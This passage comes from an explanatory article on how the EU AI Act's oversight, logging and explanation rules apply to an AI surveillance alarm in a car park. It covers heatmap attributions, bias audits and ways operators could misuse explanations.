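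| Article 14, human oversight | Overseers can interpret the output, stay aware of over-reliance, and override or stop the system | 2 December 2027 | Partly, if it helps them interpret the output |
| Article 14, verification | Two competent people separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Article 26, organisations using the system | They assign trained overseers and generally keep logs for at least six months. Police searches of recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation | 2 December 2027 | No |
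| Article 86, explanation | Someone whom a decision seriously affects can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | In practice 2 December 2027, since it depends on the high-risk rules | Partly |

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a method of explanation. Official technical standards could, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, and it covers quality management.

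An attribution explains the score, which is only one step in the decision that Article 86 concerns. Suppose the car park system used face recognition and so counted as high-risk, and a guard detained the man after an alarm. Even if the attribution were perfectly faithful, a strip of frames could show him only that the score rose when he reached the car. He would also need to know who confirmed the alarm, what they saw, whether anyone checked the match, and what persuaded the guard to act.

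### Challenging an alarm, and misusing an explanation

The jacket test could decide a complaint by the man in the car park, because it shows that the same act in a plain coat would have raised no alarm. A claim of discrimination, however, needs a pattern across many cases. An auditor could change the apparent skin tone of the person in 500 saved alarm clips and count how many alarms disappear. If 60 disappear, and an equally large change to the colour of a wall in the same clips removes only 10, the detector probably treats people differently by skin tone.

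The Omnibus makes some of this work easier through its new Article 4a, which lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This is allowed only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, so an auditor should try edited clips first. No other party may have access to the sensitive data, which could keep it from an independent auditor or the person making the complaint. The article permits organisations that only use a system to run such tests but does not require them to.

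An operator that uses the same tools to learn that hoods cause most of its false alarms can retrain the detector, and may use the money saved on human review to buy more cameras. This would reduce baseless stops but put more people under surveillance. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the surveillance was justified in the first place, which attribution cannot determine.

A highlight can also make a weak alarm look like strong evidence. Software often scales each heatmap to its own brightest point, so the map for an alarm scored 0.61 can look as bright as the map for one scored 0.95. A red outline around the man's hand suggests that the system detected an attempted theft, even if removing the hand would lower the score by only 0.05. Park and colleagues warn that incorrect explanations or biased selection of evidence could affect human judgement in surveillance. An operator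 who wants to defend an alarm can also try several methods and fill-ins and disclose only the most incriminating map.

Reviewers should record their judgement of the clip before they see any highlights. The screen should show how far the score is above the threshold and what the score becomes without the highlighted evidence. If the alarm would have gone off without that evidence, the highlight should be labelled to show this. Someone who contests a decision should receive every attribution the operator ran, along with the settings. They should also be able to have an independent expert rerun the model on the saved frames with edits of their choice.
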